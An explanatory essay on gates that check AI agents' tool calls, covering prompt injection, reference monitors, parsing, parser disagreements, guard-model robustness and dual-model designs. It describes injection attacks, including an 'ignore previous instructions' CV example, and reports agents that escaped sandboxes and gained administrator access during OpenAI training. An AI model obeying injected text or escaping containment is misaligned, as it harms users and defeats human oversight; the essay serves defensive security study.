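# Can an enforcement layer interpret agent outputs without being steered by them?

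## The gate between an agent and its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, fetch a web page, send an email or run a command on the user's computer. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its arguments. In many agents, another component, called the gate or enforcement layer, inspects the call before anything runs. The gate allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person, following a policy that states which calls may run, in formal rules or ordinary language.

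Gates exist because models make mistakes and because outsiders can manipulate them. But the request a gate inspects is text that the model wrote, possibly while working from material that an attacker wrote. Words meant as data, such as the body of an email, therefore reach the gate that has to judge them.

### One request, two tool calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into one text. The model reads this text and writes a call to the tool that fetches pages, with the page's address as the argument. The gate checks the call and allows it because the user named the page. The tool runs, and the program appends the page's contents to the text. The model reads the whole text again, including the page,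 and writes a second call: `send_email(recipient, body)`. The gate checks this call too. If the gate allows it, the email is sent, and no later check can undo that.

The recipient in a `send_email` call is an authority-bearing argument, meaning that it determines where power is directed or what the computer executes. File paths and commands are also authority-bearing. The body is a content argument, which carries material for someone to read. A mistake in the body may embarrass the user, while a mistake in the recipient may send the boss's summary to a stranger. The model produced both values after reading the same page, and the bare call doesn't record whether the address came from the user's contacts or from that page.

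### Prompt injection

Suppose the page's author has hidden a line in it telling any AI reader to send its summary to a different address. If the model complies, a stranger has decided where the user's summary goes. This is prompt injection, in which text in material an agent reads makes the model follow someone other than its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses nearly the same example to distinguish trusted from untrusted input. It treats the prompt as trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and the data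 as untrusted because it comes from outside sources, including retrieved documents, web pages and whatever a tool call returns.

The attacker in these cases never interacts with the agent directly, and only has to place text where the application is likely to retrieve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) named this variant indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion engines. The problem has persisted through several generations of models since early 2023. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had compromised AI agents in four different ways within ten days, with targets ranging from the browser agent Claude for Chrome to agents' stored memories.

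This problem is hard to fix because a language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's web page. Developers can add markers that label the page as data, and they can train a model to give those markers weight, but the markers are tokens too. As David C puts it, these methods lay a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that does not have one.

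Older systems do have a way to separate instructions from data. SQL injection was once a serious problem for databases. An attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form, and the database runs it. Prepared statements (also known as parameterised queries) prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database works out what the query means before the user's text goes into the blank. The database can then only treat whatever the attacker types as a value, such as a name or number.

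Computer memory offers a second example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule called W⊕X, under which the operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, never both. If an attacker writes code into a writable region, the processor will not run it. The rule has a gap, which the paper concedes in a footnote. Attackers learned to combine pieces of code that were already in executable memory, so that they needed to inject only data. W⊕X still blocks the easier attack, running injected code, and hardware enforces the rule every time.

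Christodorescu and colleagues list building the equivalent for a language model as an open research problem, beginning with the lack of a precise definition of separation. Strict separation might not even be desirable. An agent that learns to use a service by reading its documentation, or that follows a link it finds on a page, is acting on instructions it found in data, and people want agents partly for this. Separation also wouldn't stop hostile data from corrupting the arguments of a tool call, which can happen even when the model obeys none of that data. In the email example, the page might list a false contact address for the boss, and the model could copy it without following any instruction from the page.

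David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way that SQL injection is. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which a privileged program makes a request on behalf of someone who lacks the privilege. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool the model can use, and constrain those tools with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code rather than another language model. David C also cites a rule of thumb, from a public exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing information from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's.

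The rule is attractive, but it forbids the task in our example. The author of a random web page has no right to send email from the user's account, so under the rule a model that has read the page may not send email either, and the summary never reaches the boss. A gate that checks each call is meant to let the harmless email through and block the dangerous one.

### What counts as steering

A gate between an agent and its tools has to read what the model wrote, and its verdict should depend in part on that text. Suppose the policy allows email only to the boss. If an injected sentence on a web page leads the agent to change the recipient from the boss to a stranger, the verdict changes from allow to block. Untrusted text has in a sense influenced the gate, but in the way the policy specifies.

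Two messages to the stranger might differ only in the body. One body is a plain summary, and the other adds an argument that the message is routine and should be approved. If the gate blocks the first message and allows the second, the argument has steered it. Steering is an effect of untrusted text on how the gate reads or decides, beyond the effect the policy assigns to that text.

For this policy the condition is easy to write down. Let G(r, b) be the gate's verdict on an email with recipient r and body b. Since the policy mentions only recipients, a gate free of steering satisfies

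G(r, b) = G(r, b′)

for every recipient r and every pair of bodies b and b′. Some policies do give the body a role, for instance by forbidding card numbers in outgoing mail. The equation then has to hold only for pairs of bodies that the policy treats alike. Two messages without card numbers must get the same verdict, however persuasive one of them is.

Steering is only one kind of error. If a gate's rule misspells the boss's address, the gate will block correctly addressed emails to the boss every time, but no text in the body can change that. Another gate may give sensible verdicts on thousands of ordinary emails and still reverse its verdict when a body is written to persuade it. A gate's accuracy on ordinary emails is therefore weak evidence of whether it can be steered.

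The boundary between data and instructions can fail in three places. It can fail in the agent, when the model follows instructions in the page and writes a call the user never wanted. The gate exists to catch this failure, so its designers should assume it will happen. The boundary can also fail in the gate's parser, the code that turns the raw text of a call into a tool name and a set of arguments. If the parser and the tool divide the text differently, the gate approves one call and the tool runs another, and this can happen without anyone being persuaded. Finally, it can fail in the gate's judgment, when the parser works correctly but the language model or hurried employee deciding on the call treats the contents of the body as a reason to approve it. Fixing one of these failures does little to fix the others. For example, a flawless parser still passes a persuasive body intact to the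 model or person deciding, who can still be persuaded by it.

### What computer security asks of a gate

The idea of such a gate is much older than AI agents. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders away was not enough, because a hostile user might have a legitimate account and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's solution, a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells.

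The panel set three requirements for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, the system invokes it every time, and it is small enough for people to be sure they have analyzed and tested it completely. Anderson then showed how a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor would bring the monitor to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The size requirement is hard to meet for any gate built on a language model, because nobody can inspect the model's billions of parameters line by line.

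The requirement that the check always happen is called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it the primary underpinning of a protection system. The paper describes a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A gate on `send_email` achieves little if the agent can also open a command line and send mail from there. Complete mediation also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and agents make this difficult in a way that Saltzer and Schroeder did not face. Every request comes from the model, but the instruction behind it may have come from the user or from a web page. Much of the work on labels, which mark how far to trust each value, aims to recover where the instruction came from.

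The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For an email gate, this includes the gate's code, its parser, the stored policy, the underlying operating system and the link that carries an approved call to the tool. If the gate relies on a language model to help decide, that model is in the base too. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, puts the agent outside the base and uses a security kernel to contain it. The base still includes the kernel, three adapters, a subsystem that hooks into the operating system and the cryptographic routines. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), most agents took on the functions of an operating system within three years but treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that a running program may be hostile. Protections for these agents were added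 late and were mostly advisory.

A gate also needs a default for calls it cannot decide on, for example because a check has timed out or no rule covers the call. A fail-closed gate refuses the call and a fail-open gate lets it proceed. According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, designers end up with fail-open systems because they want to keep the product functioning and so limit administration and support costs. Its example is a network switch that normally sends traffic only to its intended destination. When the switch's address table overflows, it may broadcast all traffic instead, which lets an eavesdropper listen in.

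Saltzer and Schroeder give the classic argument for refusing by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon complains about, while a mistake in one that lists forbidden things tends to allow access, which nobody notices in normal use. In our example, the fail-closed gate leaves the boss without a summary and annoys the user, who may switch the gate off if this happens often. But with a fail-open gate, anything that prevents the gate from reaching a decision lets the tool call through.

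### The model as an untrusted component

In a paper first published in May 2026 and revised that November, Christodorescu and colleagues build on these older ideas to argue that designers should treat the model that powers an agent as an untrusted component and have the surrounding system enforce the security rules. They examine eleven real attacks and identify which principle each one broke. In one, a malicious ticket in the issue tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a developer's machine after the developer had turned off manual approval. Small changes of wording were enough to get past the model's own safeguards. Tighter file permissions would have limited the damage, though they acknowledge that the right permissions depend on the task. These after-the-fact diagnoses make it plausible that system-level rules would have stopped the attacks, but nobody reran the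 attacks with the rules in place.

The paper argues that a model is a poor choice as the only boundary, even as models become harder to fool. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so authorisation that depends on a model's interpretation is unreliable. A model's behaviour is also fragile. It can vary from one run to the next, and even a model set to answer identical inputs identically can produce a forbidden action when an attacker alters the input. A reference monitor checks the requested action itself, whatever led the model to request it. The paper accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

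On this view, adding another model as a guard does not solve the problem, because attackers can optimise against the model and the guard separately and then defeat both together. The paper calls such guards "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". Classical security accepts some probability of failure when mathematics bounds it, as in cryptography, but a guard model has no such bound and no formal specification of what it should allow.

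Some recent evidence suggests that robustness is also harder to train than it looks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times over. A more varied collection might do better, so this doesn't prove that robust models are impossible. It supports a warning Anderson gave 54 years ago about teams hired to break into computers, that a team's failure shows only that the system's security is unknown.

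The reply's argument from fragility seems right. If a rule says that mail may go only to the boss, and ordinary code enforces it on every route by which mail can leave, then no page can cause the system to email a stranger. A model's test scores cannot support that kind of guarantee. The argument from ambiguity is weaker, because someone still has to resolve the ambiguity when translating the user's wishes into a formal policy, and the authors count that translation among the unsolved problems. They would let models plan and interpret, provided that something independent authorises each protected action.

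An objection from the opposite direction is that capable models will escape any system meant to contain them. The paper discusses a case from internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, where some of the models' safeguards were disabled. Agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between supposedly separate sandboxes and get around network restrictions. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed the agents. Christodorescu and colleagues interpret this as a failure of complete mediation, because the package service could make unchecked outside requests on the agents' behalf.

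The diagnosis is convincing, but it is a little too easy as a defence of the position, since almost any escape can be described afterwards as a route that somebody forgot to guard. In practice, engineers need to find all these routes beforehand, which the authors concede is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. Explicit rules at least let engineers build on earlier fixes. If the enforcement is correct and the meaning of the rules stays fixed, narrowing what a policy permits never reopens something it already excluded, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

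## Parsing tool arguments

To enforce a rule that email may go only to the boss, the gate has to find the recipient. The call arrives as a string of characters, which the gate's parser must divide correctly before any rule can apply. Attackers have exploited the parsers in ordinary software for decades. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an attempt to explain why parsers fail so often and how to write ones that don't.

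### Inputs as a language

LangSec's founding papers appeared in 2011. One of them, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, proposed treating the inputs a program accepts as a formal language, which is a set of strings. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly the strings in the set. For instance, a grammar for dates might generate every string of four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two more digits. A program that reads dates needs a recogniser, which is code that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others.

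Under this approach, the designer writes the grammar before the parser, and the program checks the whole input against the grammar before acting on any of it. The designer keeps the grammar as simple as the task allows. If messages don't need nested lists, the grammar shouldn't permit them, because a more expressive language needs a more powerful recogniser, and an attacker may be able to exploit the extra power.

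In much real software, programmers instead write parsers by hand and mix the checks on an input with code that is already using it. Suppose a message begins with a number giving the length of the text that follows. A badly written program sets aside that much memory and then copies in all the text, however long it is. If the text is longer than the number indicates, the program overwrites memory it was using for something else, possibly the address of the code it will run next.

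The sender of such a message can influence the program in ways its programmer never intended. Each parser flaw that allows this gives the sender another operation to use. A sender who combines enough of these operations is in effect writing software, with the crafted input as the code and the loose parser as the computer that runs it. Sassaman and colleagues call this accidental computer a weird machine.

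*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), a longer technical report by the same group, examines programs that screen database queries for SQL injection. Some of these programs relied on patterns that can be matched with a fixed amount of memory, which is not enough to track brackets nested to any depth, as SQL allows. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in the PostgreSQL grammar where such nesting occurs, contrary to another research team's claim that it did not come up in practice. They recommend a tool called Dejector, which starts from a list of the queries an application legitimately makes and deletes every grammar rule that those queries don't use. This leaves a much smaller language, and a recogniser for it rejects any query with an unfamiliar structure.

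### What algorithms can decide about grammars

The advice to keep languages simple rests on theorems about what algorithms can decide. One basic question is whether a string belongs to a language. When a gate and a tool each have their own parser, it also matters whether two grammars generate the same language. Whether an algorithm can decide these questions depends on how expressive the grammars are.

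| Class of language | What recognises it | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars generate the same language? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A machine with fixed memory | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A machine with a stack that never has to guess | Yes |
| Unambiguous context-free | A machine with a stack that may have to guess, though each string has only one structure | Open as of 2023 |
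| Context-free in general | A machine with a stack that may have to guess | No |
| Context-sensitive | A machine with memory proportional to the input | No |
| Unrestricted | A general-purpose computer | No |

A stack is a memory in which the machine can reach only the most recent item. This suits nested brackets, because each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. For unrestricted grammars, no algorithm can always tell whether a string belongs to the language.

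*Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) states that no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary context-free grammars are equivalent, or whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is unambiguous. Around 2000, Géraud Sénizergues proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic languages. The founding LangSec papers are slightly wrong about the cases in between. One treats equivalence as undecidable for every class above the deterministic languages, and the other states that all unambiguous grammars are deterministic. Even-length palindromes are a counterexample to the second claim, because each has only one structure but a machine reading from left to right can't know when it has reached the middle. *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved back in 1966?* (2022) and *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars*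 (2023) both treat the unambiguous case as open.

These undecidability results show only that no single algorithm can correctly determine, in every case, whether two grammars match. Engineers can still prove that two particular grammars match, and they don't need to if the gate and the tool share one parser. The technical report's claim that no "80/20" engineering approximation is possible for such problems is therefore stronger than the mathematics supports.

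The theorems also guarantee less than a gate needs, because two parsers can accept exactly the same strings and still interpret them differently. If a call contains the same key twice with different values, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. Sassaman and colleagues describe this problem in web addresses, where the standards let each programmer decide how to handle repeated keys.

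### Four checks on a JSON call

Tool calls commonly travel as JSON, a notation for nested lists and named values. Sassaman and colleagues singled JSON out in 2011 as close to what they would recommend, since it allows nesting but little else. If the email tool from the earlier example also took a priority from 1 to 5, the arguments of a call might look like this:

`{"recipient": "boss@example.com", "body": "Here is the summary.", "priority": 2}`

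The gate first checks the call's syntax, such as whether brackets match and quotation marks are closed. It then compares the call with a schema, which describes the arguments each tool takes. The schema might require a recipient and a body, both text, allow an optional whole-number priority, and forbid any other arguments. Next, the gate checks that values are within range, and would reject a priority of 900. Many schema languages can also express ranges, so one piece of software often does both checks.

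The earlier checks don't cover meaning. Nothing in the call can show whether this address belongs to the boss or whether the user wanted this email sent. If a web page has tricked the model into changing the recipient, the new address is still well-formed, and the call passes every earlier check. The body also passes, whatever it contains, because the schema only requires text. A schema protects more when it allows fewer values, and some designs let a model that has read untrusted material pass on only values such as yes or no, which can't hold an instruction.

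Much software now depends on these checks. For their 2025 workshop paper, *Research Report: AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, to analyse its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured outputs, meaning answers in a fixed format such as JSON, and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. So a parser had to interpret the model's output in roughly half the requests at this one company. The paper adds that programmers usually extend these parsers piecemeal and run them alongside the main application without isolation.

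The same paper surveys five founders of start-ups backed by Y Combinator. Four used structured outputs or similar restricted languages, and one had developed a custom parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono call the survey anecdotal. They conclude that securing AI systems is inherently a LangSec problem. Their evidence shows that parsers are widely exposed to model output, which is a reason to write them carefully, but not how often parser flaws cause harm. A correct parser also would not stop the well-formed email to a stranger.

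### Forcing the model to write valid calls

A provider can prevent the model from writing malformed calls instead of rejecting them afterwards. For each token it writes, a model assigns a probability to every candidate and picks one. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program checks the output so far against a grammar before each token and rules out every candidate that could not lead to a valid string. If the schema requires a whole number next, the model can only pick digits or a minus sign. Von Hippel and Miyazono credit Willard and Louf with pioneering a version that handles nested structures.

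Constrained decoding guarantees that the output fits the grammar, provided the software is correct and the model reaches the end of its output. Some similar-sounding features guarantee less. OpenAI's JSON mode, for example, did not ensure that the output matched the developer's schema. But constrained decoding restricts only the form of a call, so a model can still produce a correctly formatted call that emails a stranger.

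The method also has practical limits. Czapla (2026) tried Anthropic's version in February 2026 for *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* and found that it accepted at most 20 strictly checked tools and 24 optional parameters. With 15 tools, preparing the grammar took about a minute, and the model then took twice as long to answer. Czapla also found that models from several companies, when run without strict decoding, sometimes called a tool that the developer had not offered, and that the company's interface passed the call on. With strict decoding, the model tended to use a tool it did have for the same purpose. Developers can block unlisted tools with a simple check in their own code, which compares the name in each call with the list of permitted tools before running anything.

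A gate needs its own checks even when the provider constrains the output. Otherwise the provider's decoder becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the gate won't catch the decoder's errors or malformed calls that bypass the decoder.

### Arguments that are programs

Coding agents often have a tool that takes a string and runs it as a shell command, like one typed into a terminal. The tool's schema requires only text, so every command satisfies it. The gate can also parse the command, since shells have a syntax. That would show the words in the command and how they fit together, but the policy is about what the command does when it runs.

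A better parser cannot remove the limit the gate faces here. Rice's theorem covers properties of what programs in a general-purpose language do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No gate can always determine whether a program would send an email. If one could, it could also determine whether any program that sends no email finishes running. We would add a final line that sends an email, and the new program would send one exactly when the original finishes. Determining whether a program finishes is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

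Rice's theorem rules out a gate that is right about every program, but not one that approves a short list of exact commands or one that refuses whatever it can't show to be harmless. Such gates will block many commands that would have done no damage. They also face a difficulty unrelated to the theorem, which is that a command's effect depends on things its text doesn't show, including which files exist on the machine and which programs the names in the command refer to.

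Databases raise the same problem. SQL was once fairly simple, but later versions added recursive queries, which made it as powerful as a general programming language. Von Hippel and Miyazono discuss agents whose database tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, although the tool could accept only queries from a small, safe part of the language. Dejector's approach would suit an application that makes the same few kinds of query every day, but it would work much less well for an analyst's assistant, because the analyst wants it to write unfamiliar queries.

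A developer can also replace one powerful tool with several narrow ones. If a tool takes a file name and deletes that file, the gate can check the name instead of having to interpret an arbitrary command. If the agent needs to run programs, the developer can limit what those programs can reach. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggest running database tools on a temporary copy of the data, and code in an environment with no network access. The gate then no longer has to predict what the program will do, but someone has to make sure that the isolated environment has no unguarded connections to the outside.

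### A protocol too weak to hold a program

Agents also send messages to each other, and *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language for this that follows LangSec's advice throughout. Every message in CBCL (Common Business Communication Language) is a nested list in brackets, such as `(ask @alice "Status of task-42?")`. The language has eight built-in message types. Agents can also define new types, grouped into sets called dialects, and teach them to one another while running. Adding types this way could turn a simple language into a programming language.

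CBCL prevents that by restricting the definitions. No definition may refer to itself, directly or through other definitions, and none may change the eight built-in types. Each dialect must also declare resource limits of at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking. O'Connor used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. A proof was needed because combining two deterministic languages can produce one that isn't. In CBCL, each message in a dialect starts with the dialect's unique name, so the name always determines which rules the parser applies.

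O'Connor also proved that a parser written in Lean accepts exactly the messages in the specified grammar. A faster parser written in Rust, meant for everyday use, has no such proof, but O'Connor tests whether it accepts and rejects the same inputs as the verified one. Speed is not an obstacle, since the Rust parser parses and checks a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds.

The guarantees cover the form of a message. O'Connor acknowledges that they don't make two agents agree on what a message means or cover the tools an agent uses after reading it. The dialects also can't express some useful checks, such as adding up the items on an invoice. O'Connor argues that CBCL addresses the parsing weakness behind prompt injection, because its parser never confuses instructions with data. That is true of the parser, but the quoted question in an `ask` message may go to a language model, which can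 still take the text as an instruction.

### When the gate and the tool disagree

A gate protects a tool only if both extract the same recipient, path or number from a call. Sassaman and colleagues give a well-known example from web security, where a certificate confirms a website's identity. The authority that issued certificates treated a certain character as part of a site's name, while some browsers treated it as the end of the name. Because these rules differed, though each was consistent on its own, the authority could approve a certificate for one site and a browser would accept it for another.

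Several tools for screening database queries shared a weakness. They parsed queries with a grammar for standard SQL, while the database used its own dialect. Dejector avoids this mismatch by using PostgreSQL's own grammar, but that ties the checker to one revision of the database.

If a gate quietly repairs a malformed tool call, the tool may interpret the call differently than the gate did. This is a reason to distrust parsers that follow Postel's Law, an old maxim of internet engineering that programs should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. A strict gate would reject the call and return a clear error so that the model can try again.

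Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, measured this kind of agreement in Oathpost, a system for controlling agents that Shaw built. Oathpost can intercept a call in any of four places:

- a wrapper around the tool, inside the agent's own program
- a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools
- a proxy on the agent's network connection
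- a hook, which is a program that a coding agent runs before each tool call

Code at each point translates the call into a request to one shared service, which holds the policy and makes the decision. In the larger of two sets of tests, Shaw used 1,540 cases, most of them machine-generated, to compare the other three points with the wrapper. Whenever another point could handle a case and reached a decision, its decision, reasons and audit record matched the wrapper's. This held for all 1,865 comparisons in each of three runs.

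In five further cases the hook reached no decision because the input contained a whole number too large for its code to serialise, or write out in a standard text form. The hook serialised each input to measure its size. When this failed, it wrongly treated the input as too long and stopped before consulting the policy. The policy had a rule for these numbers, which the other three points applied correctly. If the session was fail-closed, the hook refused the call. If it was fail-open, which is the default, Oathpost did not stop the call, and the outcome depended on the coding agent's own permission checks. Neither mode left a record of a decision.

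None of the handwritten test cases had included such a number. The mistake was in a preliminary check based on a false assumption about what the policy service would accept, so it was not quite a disagreement between two parsers. Designers tend to add such checks as a precaution, and Shaw suggests examining them first in other systems.

The 1,865 matches also have to be weighed against the many cases that each point couldn't carry at all. For example, an ordinary web request has no place to record whom an agent is acting for, so the proxy can't pass that information to the policy.

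| Interception point | Cases compared | Cases it could not carry | Due only to the test set-up | Due at least partly to the interception point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 (78%) | 878 | 317 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 (24%) | 0 | 367 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 1,188 (77%) | 857 | 331 |

Much of the gap at the gateway and the hook comes from how Shaw's test code drives them, so the figures of 77% and 78% overstate the products' limits. The rest of the gap is still a fifth to a quarter of all cases at each point. Missing information can also have worse effects than a wrong answer in a test, because if a call arrives without a destination, Oathpost marks any rule about destinations as not applicable and allows the call. A company could write a list of approved destinations, install only a gateway that never reports destinations, and have no control over where its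 data goes.

Shaw also checked whether the tests could detect ten kinds of deliberate fault, such as dropping a call's arguments on the way to the policy service or reversing the service's decision. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could have made a difference. In 97 of the 217 cases with dropped arguments, however, the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the original call with the request that reached the policy service revealed the loss. A test that checked only decisions would have missed the fault in these cases, and the gate would have failed once someone wrote a rule about the missing argument.

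The perfect score is limited evidence because the faults came from the test suite's own catalogue. The tests did worse on small changes to the source code. They missed 73 of 149 changes at the interception points, although some of those had no effect on behaviour. The policy service runs two separate implementations of the policy and returns no answer if they disagree. When Shaw altered this part, 66% of the altered versions that loaded produced a disagreement and 25% passed every test. In five altered versions, the error was in code that both implementations shared, so both gave the same wrong answer. It was caught only by comparison with an expected result that a person had written down.

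Shaw wrote the system, the tests and the list of faults, and used invented requests with no real coding agent. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how often gates in general disagree. It does show that four routes to one correct policy can apply it differently, because one confirmed defect is enough to establish that.

Other projects use the same basic method, differential testing, in which engineers give two programs the same inputs and compare the results. The developers of Cedar, a language for authorisation rules, run randomly generated inputs through both their Rust program and a model of it written in Lean. These tests can find disagreements that nobody thought to look for, but they can't prove that none remain.

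### The same action in different words

When the gate is itself a language model, it may react to the notation of a call as well as its content. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested eleven such guards by rewriting recorded agent actions from existing benchmarks, each as a line of Python and as a shell command. Ordinary code did the rewriting and parsed each result back to confirm that the tool and its arguments had not changed. A guard that judges only the action should give the same verdict on every version.

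The strongest general-purpose models came close. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its verdicts on the 1,220 actions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, and no error rate for a frontier model moved by more than 3.4 percentage points. Four of the five guards built specially for agents did much worse, with false-positive rates that rose by 21 to 47 points when the same AgentDojo actions appeared as shell commands. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless actions to 29%. It also caught somewhat more of the dangerous ones, but its average accuracy across the two groups still fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

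Three of those four guards were designed to judge whole plans or sequences of actions and performed poorly here even on the original calls, so the fourth, TS-Guard, is more informative. The fifth specialised guard, StepGuard, hardly changed. It received each call already split into a tool name and arguments, but so did three of the guards that changed a great deal, so that format alone can't explain its stability. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the reason.

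No attacker chose the wording in these tests, and the main effect was that guards blocked too many harmless actions. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small general-purpose model, instead blocked fewer harmless actions on a second benchmark and caught dangerous ones about as often as before. Most guards also changed some verdicts when the agent's explanation of why it was acting was removed. Removing it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's false positives on AgentDojo by 3.2 points, because the explanations there tended to repeat the injected instruction. A guard's score on neatly formatted JSON calls is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave with an agent that writes commands.

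A parser of about forty lines completely fixes the problem with the rewritten calls. It converts each one back to its original form before the guard checks it, so the guard gives the same verdict as it did on the original. This works because every command in the test was a single tool call written in another form. Agents also write commands with loops and conditions, where the action depends on what the program finds when it runs, and these may not reduce to a single call.

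## Restricting messages to types that cannot hold instructions

Even a strict parser passes on the text inside an argument unchanged, and a language model that reads that text may follow instructions in it. Some designs therefore use one model to read untrusted text and another to act, and limit what the first can send to the second. The strictest designs allow no text through. Others allow numbers and choices from a fixed list, which cannot contain a sentence.

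### Opaque variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. The controller, ordinary software that sits between them, stores untrusted text and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can pass on this name, called an opaque variable, but cannot read the text it refers to.

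Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, so the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the output as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

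Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and one mistake that lets text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. A manipulated summary might also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

The name "dual-LLM" has since been used for weaker designs too. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool's output and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is prompted not to reproduce anything that looks like an instruction, so the protection depends on that model following its prompt after reading the attacker's text. Test results for this version are therefore weak evidence about Willison's.

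Even the strict version has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found while designing a successor called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the address into a variable. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the variable may hold the attacker's address, and the privileged model sends the document there without seeing the address.

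The attacker in this example changed only a value the plan uses, not the plan itself. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026), separating the models stops an attacker from controlling the plan (control flow), but attacker-controlled values (data flow) call for labels that record where each value came from.

### Tasks that depend on the hidden text

A privileged model that can't read an email can't let the email decide what to do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make this limit precise. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's data are d, counting a variable as the same argument whatever it holds. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for all possible data:

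⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over every possible d.

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. Summarising them first is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. But if the user wants a calendar event only when one of the emails contains a meeting request, the task is data-dependent, because the emails' content determines whether an extra call is needed.

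Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by hand:

| Environment | Data-independent, no model needs to read the text | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Opaque variables alone would rule out few office and travel tasks but more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, even though the file is untrusted.

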